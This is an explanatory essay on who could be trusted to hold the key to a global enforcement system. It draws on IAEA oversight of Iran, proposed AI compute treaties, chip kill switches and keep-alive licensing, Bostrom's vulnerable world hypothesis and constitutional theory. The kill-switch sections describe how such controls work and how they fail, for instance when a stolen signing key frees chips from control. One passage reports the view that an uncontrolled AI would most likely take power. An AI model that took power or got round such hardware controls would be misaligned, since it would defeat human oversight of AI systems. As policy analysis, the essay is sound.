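# Who would control a global enforcement system, and whether any custodian could be trusted with it

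## What a global enforcement system is and what it means to hold its key

A global enforcement system is one that can detect a prohibited activity anywhere in the world and stop it. No complete system exists, though treaty inspections of nuclear plants are a partial example. Proposals for stronger systems usually respond to a danger that one laboratory or company could impose on everyone else, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its makers cannot control. Holding the system's key means having the effective power to decide what it watches, what it forbids and when it acts. A person or body that holds the key, or a share of it, is a custodian. Official titles may not show who has this power. If a minister signs the orders but a technician runs the only machine that carries them out, the technician holds at least part of the key.

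### Watching, deciding and acting

Enforcement requires the power to watch, to decide and to act. Watching means gathering information through sensors, inspections or records of who owns which computer chips. Deciding means defining violations and judging whether a particular case is one. Acting means arrest, sanctions, shutdown or, in extreme cases, military force. A police state may keep all three powers in one ministry. International bodies generally separate them, and the case of Iran's nuclear programme shows how much a party can do with only one.

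Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, monitor for breaches. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, describes what happens next in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. The inspectors report a breach to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a political body of 35 states. The Board decides whether the breach amounts to "noncompliance" that it should report to the UN Security Council, which can then act, for instance by imposing sanctions. According to Francois Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions.

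Iran has no official role in this chain, but it could obstruct monitoring by denying inspectors access. It had kept them out of the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, so the agency could not establish what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access impossible. Russia and China had voted against the resolution and can veto Security Council action, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged such action unlikely.

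The power to decide is less visible. In 2004, as Jenkins recounts, inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had secretly produced small quantities of fissile material, and that some officials had taken steps that looked like concealment. The Board accepted the government's assurance that it had not known, and made no finding of noncompliance. Jenkins thinks later events supported the Board's decision, but the matter still ended because the Board chose to end it.

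In each instance a party used one power to block enforcement. Turning the system against an innocent target is harder because the other custodians have to agree, but a watcher they trust can persuade them with false or careless evidence. The risk is clearest when one government holds all the powers. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after attacks on US embassies in Africa. The United States gathered the evidence, judged it and acted on it, then apparently failed to persuade critics that the plant had made weapons.

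Controlling one of the system's powers does not always determine the outcome. Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, the day after the Board passed a resolution finding Iran in noncompliance and more than a year before the Board reported that breach to the Security Council. A veto over action matters little when someone outside the system is able and willing to act alone. In the 1961 article that Roberts revisits, the strategist Fred Iklé argued more generally that a state tempted to cheat will consider whether it can discourage, dodge or absorb the penalty, as well as whether inspectors will catch it.

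### Broad and narrow systems

How much power the key gives its holder depends on what the system has to monitor. A broad system monitors people, and the extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of continuous surveillance of a whole population. Only a broad system would reliably catch someone making the dangerous thing in a private house with ordinary equipment. A narrow system, which monitors a few facilities or a scarce material, can work if production takes a rare and bulky input, because inspectors can track that input and leave most people alone.

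Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, currently falls in the second category because training it takes thousands of specialised chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a narrow system that relies on this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Their draft measures training runs in arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any cluster larger than 16 top-end chips of the H100 type (about $500,000 for 16 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The plan assigns each of the three powers. A technical body coordinates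 the watching, an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China governs the agreement, and member states act, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as disrupting a forbidden project.

It is less certain that such a system would stay narrow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which would put it below the lower threshold. Eventually consumer computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try. They propose restricting the research that produces better algorithms instead, but governments would then have to monitor people as well as computers, by interviewing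 researchers, gathering intelligence on them and encouraging whistleblowers. They expect the relevant group to number only thousands or tens of thousands, and they concede that a government could misuse the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends.

The tools for monitoring chips also vary in readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Inspectors could already use cloud companies' billing records, electricity readings and site visits. Counters built into the chips, and switches that disable them, still need research and development. A narrow system built today would therefore rely heavily on human inspectors and the companies' own records, which would make the inspectors and companies custodians too.

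### Off switches and keep-alive signals

The power to act can take the form of an off switch or a keep-alive signal, which fail in opposite ways. If nobody acts, an off switch leaves the machines running, while a missing keep-alive signal stops them. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described both to Peter Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. A factory's off switch is one big lever that stops every machine. Nitzberg called this "more of an aspiration than a reality" for AI, and suggested that designers could instead build a keep-alive signal into each data-center chip. "Every minute, some message must come in," he said, and the chip does not run if the authorities do not send it.

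An off switch is simple when the custodian knows where the machine is. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that at a local level "you literally unplug a cable", but he thought a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that large AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down by unplugging just one.

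The keep-alive design avoids the need to reach hidden machines. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) observes that nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The proposed chip would contain thousands of tiny security circuits, each controlling a small but necessary function. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, who signs it with a secret cryptographic key to create a licence valid only for that number. If the circuit finds that the signature is genuine, it adds to a usage allowance. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance, and at zero the circuit stops performing its function. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Including 10,000 circuits would take up only about half a percent of the chip's area.

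Here the key is almost literal. Petrie leaves open who should hold it, mentioning domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. A dishonest custodian could misuse either device by doing something or by doing nothing:

| | Abuse by acting | Abuse by withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | The custodian shuts down a rival, a critic or a lawful competitor | The custodian leaves a friend or paymaster running in breach of the rules |
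| Keep-alive signal | The custodian goes on licensing an activity that ought to stop | The custodian stops sending, and lawful users lose their machines |

Someone who steals the signing key in Petrie's scheme can license any number of chips and so escape control altogether. If every copy of the key is destroyed, even by accident, the chips are permanently disabled. Chips also can't get new licences if the network is cut, so Petrie would let each licence last for days. A chip with a fresh licence would then keep running for days after the custodian had decided to stop it. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would stop that chip almost at once, but any brief interruption to the signal would stop everyone else's chips as well.

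Chipmakers dislike the whole idea. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and warns that hackers would target the same control. NVIDIA sells the chips and has an interest in customers' confidence, but Petrie's own list of attacks supports part of the warning. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because a country able to withhold licences would have leverage that many other states would refuse to accept.

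Institutions can have keep-alive signals as well. In September 2025, all UN sanctions on Iran were about to return automatically unless the Security Council voted for a delay. Russia and China proposed one, but only four of the fifteen members supported it, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). A year later, the mandate of the expert panel monitoring those sanctions was due to expire on 26 September 2026 unless the Council renewed it, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explained. Eleven members voted for renewal, but Russia and China voted against, and Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) attributed the defeat to their vetoes. The veto rule was the same both times, but inaction meant the return of sanctions in 2025 and the end of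 the panel's mandate in 2026. Whoever writes that default into a system therefore settles in advance which custodians will be able to block it.

### Who guards the guardians

Custodians act on behalf of other people, who have difficulty getting them to serve their interests when they cannot fully see what the custodians do. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. It also arises with company managers and elected officials, but a global enforcement system would make it worse. Its custodians would have good reason to keep their methods secret, and if real emergencies were rare, years could pass without anyone learning whether they would use the system when it was needed.

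Even honest custodians can have aims that diverge from those of the people they serve. Jenkins considers whether the IAEA's director-general, as a more neutral figure, should take over noncompliance decisions from the Board, and argues against it from experience. Before the Board's vote on Iran in September 2005, the then director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, openly tried to keep the member states, "his employers", from taking a step he opposed. Jenkins believes that ElBaradei, left to decide alone, would not have found Iran noncompliant. Jenkins represented a government on the other side of that argument, so this judgment is partisan, but ElBaradei's aims did conflict with those of the states he served, whichever side was right. Commercial interests can create a similar conflict. Vermeer told Hall that a company has little incentive to use a kill switch on its own product, given the commercial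 cost. Yet companies would operate the shutdown controls that the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still in committee in September 2026, would require.

Capture is the same problem at the scale of a whole institution, which comes to serve a group or patron instead of the public it was set up to serve. Inspectors who expect their next job to come from the industry they inspect may go easy on it, and a council of two great powers may come to treat what suits them both as what keeps the world safe. Outsiders often cannot tell whether capture has happened. For example, either a captured board or an honest one could have voted to report Iran, as the IAEA Board did in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran, Russia and China protested that the decision risked politicizing a technical matter, while the Western sponsors said they were holding Iran to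 its legal obligations.

This worry is much older than the theory. In Juvenal's sixth *Satire*, written in Rome in the late first or early second century, friends advise locking up a wife to keep her faithful. The poet answers *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("who will guard the guards themselves?"), because the wife will start by corrupting them. Modern editors suspect that someone else inserted the lines, but the problem applies to any enforcer, and a second guard appointed to watch the first would also need watching.

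People who have considered global enforcement give four main answers to the question of who could be trusted with it. Some would accept fallible custodians and build the system anyway, because they think the danger it is meant to prevent is worse than the likely abuse. Others would refuse to build it because they trust nobody with the key. Institutional designers more often propose dividing the key, so that custodians check one another and none can use it alone. Still others would have machines do the watching, judging or enforcing instead of people.

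## The case for building it even though its custodians will be fallible

The case for accepting fallible custodians starts from the danger the system is meant to prevent. Nick Bostrom developed the general argument, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement on AI is a narrower version that puts named governments in charge.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it could not un-invent the technology if it did.

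Nuclear weapons are an example of this luck, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had instead allowed anyone to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A government could close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but students would wonder why the departments had closed, some would work out the secret, and people would hide some of the materials. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would then destroy many cities. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, the authorities would resort to paid informants, frequent police raids and on-the-spot executions.

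The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from the example. It holds that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present world order, which has three features:

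- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

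Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would cause mass destruction even under threat of punishment. Police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today. If each could destroy a city, civilization would not survive.

Other black balls would cause catastrophe through ordinary motives such as fear and profit. If a new weapon let whichever state struck first escape retaliation, either of two rivals might attack for fear that the other would, even if neither wanted war. Surveillance of citizens would not prevent this, because the dangerous actors would be governments. Or a profitable activity might do slight damage each time but cause ruin once billions of people took it up, as in a much worse version of global warming.

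### Why milder remedies fall short

Halting all technological development would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, and Bostrom regards the resulting stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He thinks selective restraint makes more sense. For example, he would discourage laser methods of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. He would also speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers they protect against. This gains time but does not solve the problem where destruction remains easier than defence.

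Even if changing people's motives halved the number who want to destroy civilization, Bostrom thinks the risk would more plausibly fall by 5 or 10 percent than by half. Nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be, so nobody knows whether it would take one willing user or thousands to cause devastation. Halving the number of willing users prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one.

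A rough calculation gives figures like his. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, halving the total moves it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere across six steps, the chance that it falls between half the total and the full total is 0.3/6, or 5 percent. If the range is three steps, the chance is 10 percent.

Secrecy fails because others rediscover the idea, and the controls that work for uranium would not work for a material as common as glass. Bostrom is left with preventive policing strong enough to stop any individual and global governance strong enough to bind any state. He thinks some dangers would require both. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate policing would endanger all the others. He therefore compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens,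 even to respect a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

Bostrom also argues against waiting until a danger appears. States can take decades to agree on a treaty, and a surveillance system would take years to build, but a newly published laboratory result might leave only hours or days to respond. Governments could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would carry a risk even if nobody intended to switch it on.

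### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes an extreme form of preventive policing, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If a program detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates day and night, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer over an audio link, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest. People may remove the tag only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings and vehicles.

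Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how people could use such a system. He includes some privacy protections, such as software that blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output if the annual cost fell to about $140 per person. The $140 is hypothetical, and he does not estimate what the tags would cost.

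He devotes one sentence to supervising the officers, saying that AI programs and human overseers would closely monitor everything they do to prevent abuse. He does not say who would appoint the overseers or to whom they would answer. In a footnote, he describes a version that relies less on officers. The system would send an anonymized feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and would pass the original to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it merited investigation. Randomly chosen citizens would be hard to bribe or to select for loyalty. But the authorities would still decide what to do with the wearer, and someone would still control the software that flags suspicious behaviour.

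### What Bostrom does not claim

In April 2019 Bostrom gave a TED talk on these ideas, and Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, covered it in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. He told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identifies two weaknesses in the present world order and what a general ability to withstand a black ball would require. He also conceded "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

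In the paper, Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not judge whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall, but he claims to have found one considerable reason in their favour, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says "almost nothing" about the downsides, partly because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak.

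The few downsides he lists concern the custodians. Better social control could help despots survive rebellions, or let an intolerant majority impose itself on people with unpopular beliefs. A world government would create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, the regime might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way to govern. A world government's distance from ordinary people could also worsen the principal-agent problem.

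The hypothesis does not require the custodians to be legitimate either. Bostrom notes that, under the hypothesis, one superpower would "theoretically" be enough if it could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency. He makes a case for having a custodian, but not for any particular one, and he leaves it to others to weigh catastrophe against tyranny.

### A draft agreement for AI

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does name its custodians. Their argument is also simpler than Bostrom's. They hold that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction from superintelligent AI is unacceptable, and that a halt must bind every country because the less cautious would otherwise carry on. The agreement's US-Chinese Executive Council takes most of the important decisions:

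| Decision | Who takes it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the head of the technical body | The Council, by consensus | Four-year term, renewable once |
| Changing the limits on AI training in an emergency | The head of the technical body | The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it |
| Approving a medium-sized training run | US and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either side can refuse |
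| Inspecting a suspected site | The Council, by consensus | At most 20 inspections a year in any one country |
| Disabling chips remotely | The Council | Only if nobody can verify compliance |
| Attacking a forbidden AI project | Any member state | Last resort, with Council review afterwards |
| Amending the agreement | The Council, by consensus | Other members can only recommend changes |

The mutual veto is the main protection against abuse. Neither Washington nor Beijing could turn the Council against the other or relax the rules alone. But the consensus rule also lets each block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both governments run their own verification with their intelligence services, and by forbidding the technical body to withhold information from either government. Other countries get much less protection, because they have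 no vote on the Council unless it admits them and they cannot block amendments.

The power to attack is spread more widely. Any member with credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber-sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The target can be a country that never signed. Except in emergencies, the attacker must first try other approaches, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and must not serve as a pretext for regime change or lead to annexation. It must also publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

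A determined government could get around some of these limits. Under the draft, members must assume that any unauthorized AI development beyond the legal limits aims at superintelligence, so breaking a technical rule could supply much of the evidence used to justify a strike. The Council reviews the attack only after it has begun. If a finding of misuse requires consensus, as the draft's voting rule suggests, the United States or China could block one against itself. Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can prevent states from doing what they think their security requires, and that explicit conditions may help prevent misuse.

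Leaving the agreement would not free a country from the custodians either. The country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still attack it if it resumed forbidden work.

### The call for a United Nations framework

Support for international oversight of AI extends beyond the institute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had endorsed the idea of an AI body similar to the IAEA by the time an earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), was published. In September 2026 he warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem. "We need more than good intentions," he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

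At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

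The next day Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because their makers had to answer for them. He also praised a UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for giving every country a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A council of two would not give every country a voice. In these speeches he called for common ways to verify risks, but he did not propose a global body able to shut down a project. His position supports the premise that voluntary restraint is not enough, but leaves open who would control enforcement.

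One of the draft's two founding custodians currently opposes the idea. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, the same week that 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). That month Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

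Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and outline a path that begins with joint declarations and shared information. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, wants every country to license AI companies and exclude unsafe ones from its market, which governments could do without a global custodian.

### Replies to distrust

Supporters do not need to show that the custodians would be good people, because they can argue, among other things, that the power can be narrow. Bostrom says his argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle international disputes that could devastate civilization. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions from the training limits for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. They also propose to limit abuse through shared control,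 narrowly defined authority and transparency.

But someone has to keep the power narrow. Under the draft agreement, the technical body can redefine which research is off limits, subject to the Council's veto, and the Council can rewrite everything else. The Panopticon would have narrow prohibitions but broad surveillance. A tag that could record someone building a bomb would also record a meeting of the political opposition, and a later government could change the list of suspicious activities without installing any new cameras.

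A second reply is that someone will hold great power anyway. Scher and colleagues argue that a private company will probably build superintelligence if nobody intervenes. If the company could control it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would command the most powerful technology in the world, and there would be few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. A halt would allow time to create institutions first. Bostrom similarly argues that a careful surveillance project begun in a calm period might forestall a more dangerous one that a frightened government would otherwise start during a crisis.

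The comparison with a handful of company leaders holds only if those leaders could control the AI. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to do so, and that the AI itself would most likely take power. That is a reason to want a halt, but it also makes rule by a small group of people a less likely alternative. A halt might also only delay the concentration of power. The draft anticipates that the world will eventually build superintelligence, possibly through a globally monitored project, and whoever controlled that project would have enormous power. Bostrom notes that even a surveillance system that stayed uncorrupted might inspire others to build versions without its safeguards.

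Supporters can also point out that fallible states already guard nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, nobody has used one in war since 1945, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained one. Scher and colleagues cite inspections of nuclear facilities and restrictions on nuclear research as precedents for their plan. After the Second World War, many of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted to go further, with proposals such as the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear energy.

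Scholars disagree about how much of this record is due to good custody. Bostrom cites Lundgren's 2013 estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the risk during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, but the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believe the probability of nuclear war was always very low. Control of the weapons was also looser than official titles suggested. For part of the Cold War, the United States delegated launch authority several ranks down the chain of command, and during the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

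The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers limited reassurance. Scher and colleagues note that it probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. They consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so by their standard an AI agreement with the same record would have failed.

Fear of retaliation by other states also restrains the custodians of nuclear weapons. A single global enforcement system would have no rival of comparable strength. The nearest equivalent in the draft agreement is the veto the United States and China hold over each other, which would not protect a third country if the two agreed to act against it.

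## The case that nobody can be trusted with it

Bostrom's argument gives a reason for someone to have the power to stop a lone attacker, but does not settle who. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* imagines a gene researcher preparing mass death in a garage, and asks who the "we" would be that stops him. People who would refuse to build a global enforcement system think this question has no acceptable answer. Their case draws on eighteenth-century writers about constitutions and on modern economists, and it has four premises:

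1. Every method of choosing custodians depends on other people who must also be trusted, so no method can guarantee trustworthy custodians.
2. The custodians and their staff will be ordinary people, and some will misuse the power when it suits them.
3. A global system would have no rivals, and its subjects would have no exit or refuge, so misuse would be hard to stop.
4. Nobody should create a power that is likely to be misused and hard to take back.

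It follows that nobody should control a global enforcement system. The claims about selection and staff apply to any government, so the case against a global system in particular is that it would have no rivals, and people could not leave it or find refuge elsewhere.

### Who would choose the custodians

The selection problem is at least as old as Immanuel Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). Kant argued that people abuse their freedom at one another's expense, so they need a master to make them obey laws that apply to everyone. But he thought any master, whether a single ruler or an elected group, would also be human and need a master too. He concluded that a complete solution is impossible, because "nothing perfectly straight can be built" from wood as crooked as humanity.

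If the strongest states appoint the custodian, their governments must be trusted instead. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would have to agree on the head of the technical body. Neither could install a loyalist alone, but both might prefer a weak candidate who would not trouble them. The arrangement also breaks a rule that James Madison set out in *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay urging Americans to ratify their constitution. Madison wanted each branch of government to have "a will of its own", and therefore wanted its members to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another branch. Under the draft, the two governments being inspected would choose the chief inspector, and an inspector who hoped for a second term would have reason to keep both content.

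Madison thought that appointments should ideally come from the people. A world election would shift the need for trust to the voters and the officials who ran the ballot. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in an essay against world government for the Cato Institute, argues that voters have little reason to study policy because a single vote almost never changes the result. They would find it even harder to follow a world government than their own country's. If the custodians kept their methods secret, even diligent voters would struggle to judge them. Many people also could not vote freely. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, cites a classification under which about half the world's countries are autocracies. Those governments would presumably want to run the polling stations in their own countries.

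Elected custodians might also turn the system against an unpopular minority, though Madison thought unjust majorities would be rarer in a large and varied society, because many different groups would have to combine. A world electorate would be the most varied possible, but Madison added that a society must stay within a "practicable sphere".

Experts could recruit other experts instead. Madison accepted such an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon frees them from dependence on whoever appointed them. But someone has to decide which qualifications matter and who has them. In a small technical field, those assessors would often be the candidates' former teachers, colleagues or employers. An examination can test whether candidates understand chip design, but not whether they would refuse a bribe. Specialists may also share debatable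 assumptions about the danger. *Democratising Risk* urges researchers who study threats to humanity to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and to make the field's judgements more democratic. Permanent tenure would shield honest experts from political pressure, but it would also make it harder to dismiss anyone who proved dishonest.

Nobody chooses the winner of a lottery, and ambitious people have no advantage if they cannot volunteer. But a lottery would still require trust in the people who define the pool, run the draw and brief those selected. Those selected would depend heavily on permanent staff. A fair draw would also reproduce the prejudices of the population. Bostrom's panels of 100 citizens would send a feed to the authorities if ten members voted to do so. If 5 percent of the population would vote to investigate anyone who prayed in an unfamiliar way, the panels would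 forward about 3 percent of feeds that showed such a prayer. If 10 percent would vote that way, the panels would forward about 55 percent.

None of these methods removes the need for trust, so the first premise holds, but some require less trust than others. Bribing a hundred strangers is harder than bribing one minister, and a voter in a free country can at least help remove a bad custodian later. Kant thought the problem had no complete solution, yet in the same essay he predicted that the burden of wars and armaments would eventually drive states into a league with a united power and common laws.

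### The people on the staff

The custodians would rely on inspectors, analysts and engineers, whose ordinary worries could distort the system even if nobody plotted to abuse it. Analysts may report innocent laboratories because missing a real weapon could end their careers, while a false report might lose them only a week's work. An agency that never finds a violation may struggle to defend its budget. Inspectors on loan from a government will probably go home to work for it, and an engineer may give in to threats against a relative. Madison thought that if another branch of government controlled officials' pay, they would be independent in name only. An inspectorate that depended on annual contributions from the largest states would have the same weakness.

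The usual advice for designers of institutions comes from the philosopher David Hume's 1740s essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. Hume wrote that when people plan the checks in a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only private interest. Otherwise the public can rely only on the goodwill of its rulers, which he considered no security at all.

Hume thought the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave was true in politics but false in fact, and he explained the difference by the way people behave in groups. Concern for honour restrains individuals, but members of a party can count on their own side's approval and soon learn to ignore their opponents' complaints. Majority voting makes this worse, because if self-interest sways most members of an assembly, the whole assembly acts as if it had no honest members. A global inspectorate could develop a similar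 group loyalty if its staff believed that only they were preventing a catastrophe and that outside critics did not understand the danger.

Hume's main example shows that self-interest can also restrain an institution. The House of Commons controlled the government's money, so it could have taken the Crown's powers one by one. Hume argued that it refrained because many members wanted offices that the Crown could give them. He thought the constitution needed some of this influence, which his opponents called corruption. National governments might have a similar influence over a global inspectorate. Staff who hoped for good jobs at home would be reluctant to help the agency override their own countries, and equally reluctant to report those countries' violations.

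### Designing for the worst case

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defend Hume's maxim without claiming that most officials are dishonest. They compare a constitution to a contract with a builder. A customer picks a builder with a good reputation, then has a lawyer write the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect the customer against roguery.

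They also argue that designers should not judge a system by how officials behave on average, because bad officials do more harm than good ones can make up for. Suppose that a custodian's conduct runs from 0 (ideal) to 1 (as bad as possible), and that the harm is the square of this number. Losses from monopoly grow in the same way in Brennan and Buchanan's example. If half the custodians are at 0 and half at 1, their average conduct is ½, and the harm calculated from that average is (½)² = ¼. The actual average harm is ½, twice as much. If only one custodian in ten is at 1 and the rest are at 0, the harm calculated from average conduct is 0.01, but the actual average is 0.1, ten times as much.

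Another answer to the objection that many officials behave well is that a permanent system will have many custodians. If each head of the technical body serves the full eight years that Scher and colleagues would allow, there will be about a dozen heads in a century. Even if each has a 95 percent chance of being honest, the chance that all twelve are honest is 0.95¹², or 54 percent. The system therefore has to be able to survive a dishonest head, though one would not necessarily be a disaster.

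The claim that harm from bad custodians accelerates in this way is an assumption. It seems plausible, because courts and newspapers can correct small abuses, while a large one may silence both. But the harm from failing to act could also accelerate. Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that strict rules sometimes stop well-meaning officials from doing good. Their example is a balanced-budget rule, which might make the economy unstable. A rule that slowed the response to an engineered pandemic might lead to millions of deaths. Designers therefore have to consider the worst case from failing to act as well as from bad custodians.

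Power may also attract the wrong people. Brennan and Buchanan argue that the highest bidders in an auction for a monopoly will include whoever plans to exploit it most fully, and that competition for political office should work similarly. They suspect that people who only want to serve lack the passion to defeat rivals who want to rule.

Suspicion can make even decent people behave badly. Brennan and Buchanan describe a game in which a player gains one extra dollar by exploiting someone who cooperates, but twenty by refusing to cooperate with someone who would exploit them. Each player is mildly generous, valuing another person's dollar at ten cents, but will cooperate only if they expect at least 90 percent of the others to do the same. American and Chinese inspectors who suspected each other might also withhold information, even if most of them were honest.

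### The loss of rivals, exit and refuge

Ordinary states can also have bad rulers, but other states limit the damage. Foreign armies overthrew Nazi Germany. As Somin notes, a freer country can also weaken a dictatorship by its example, as the West did in Eastern Europe, or by accepting people who flee. Moving abroad lets people change the laws they live under. A world government would have no rival states to overthrow or weaken it, and its subjects would have nowhere else to go.

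Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, that adds up to a 63 percent risk. Somin puts it at 37 percent, which is actually the chance that the government stays democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so his assumption supports his case more strongly than he realized. The 1 percent is an illustration, though Somin thinks the annual risk could be substantially higher where most people are poor and democratic norms are weak.

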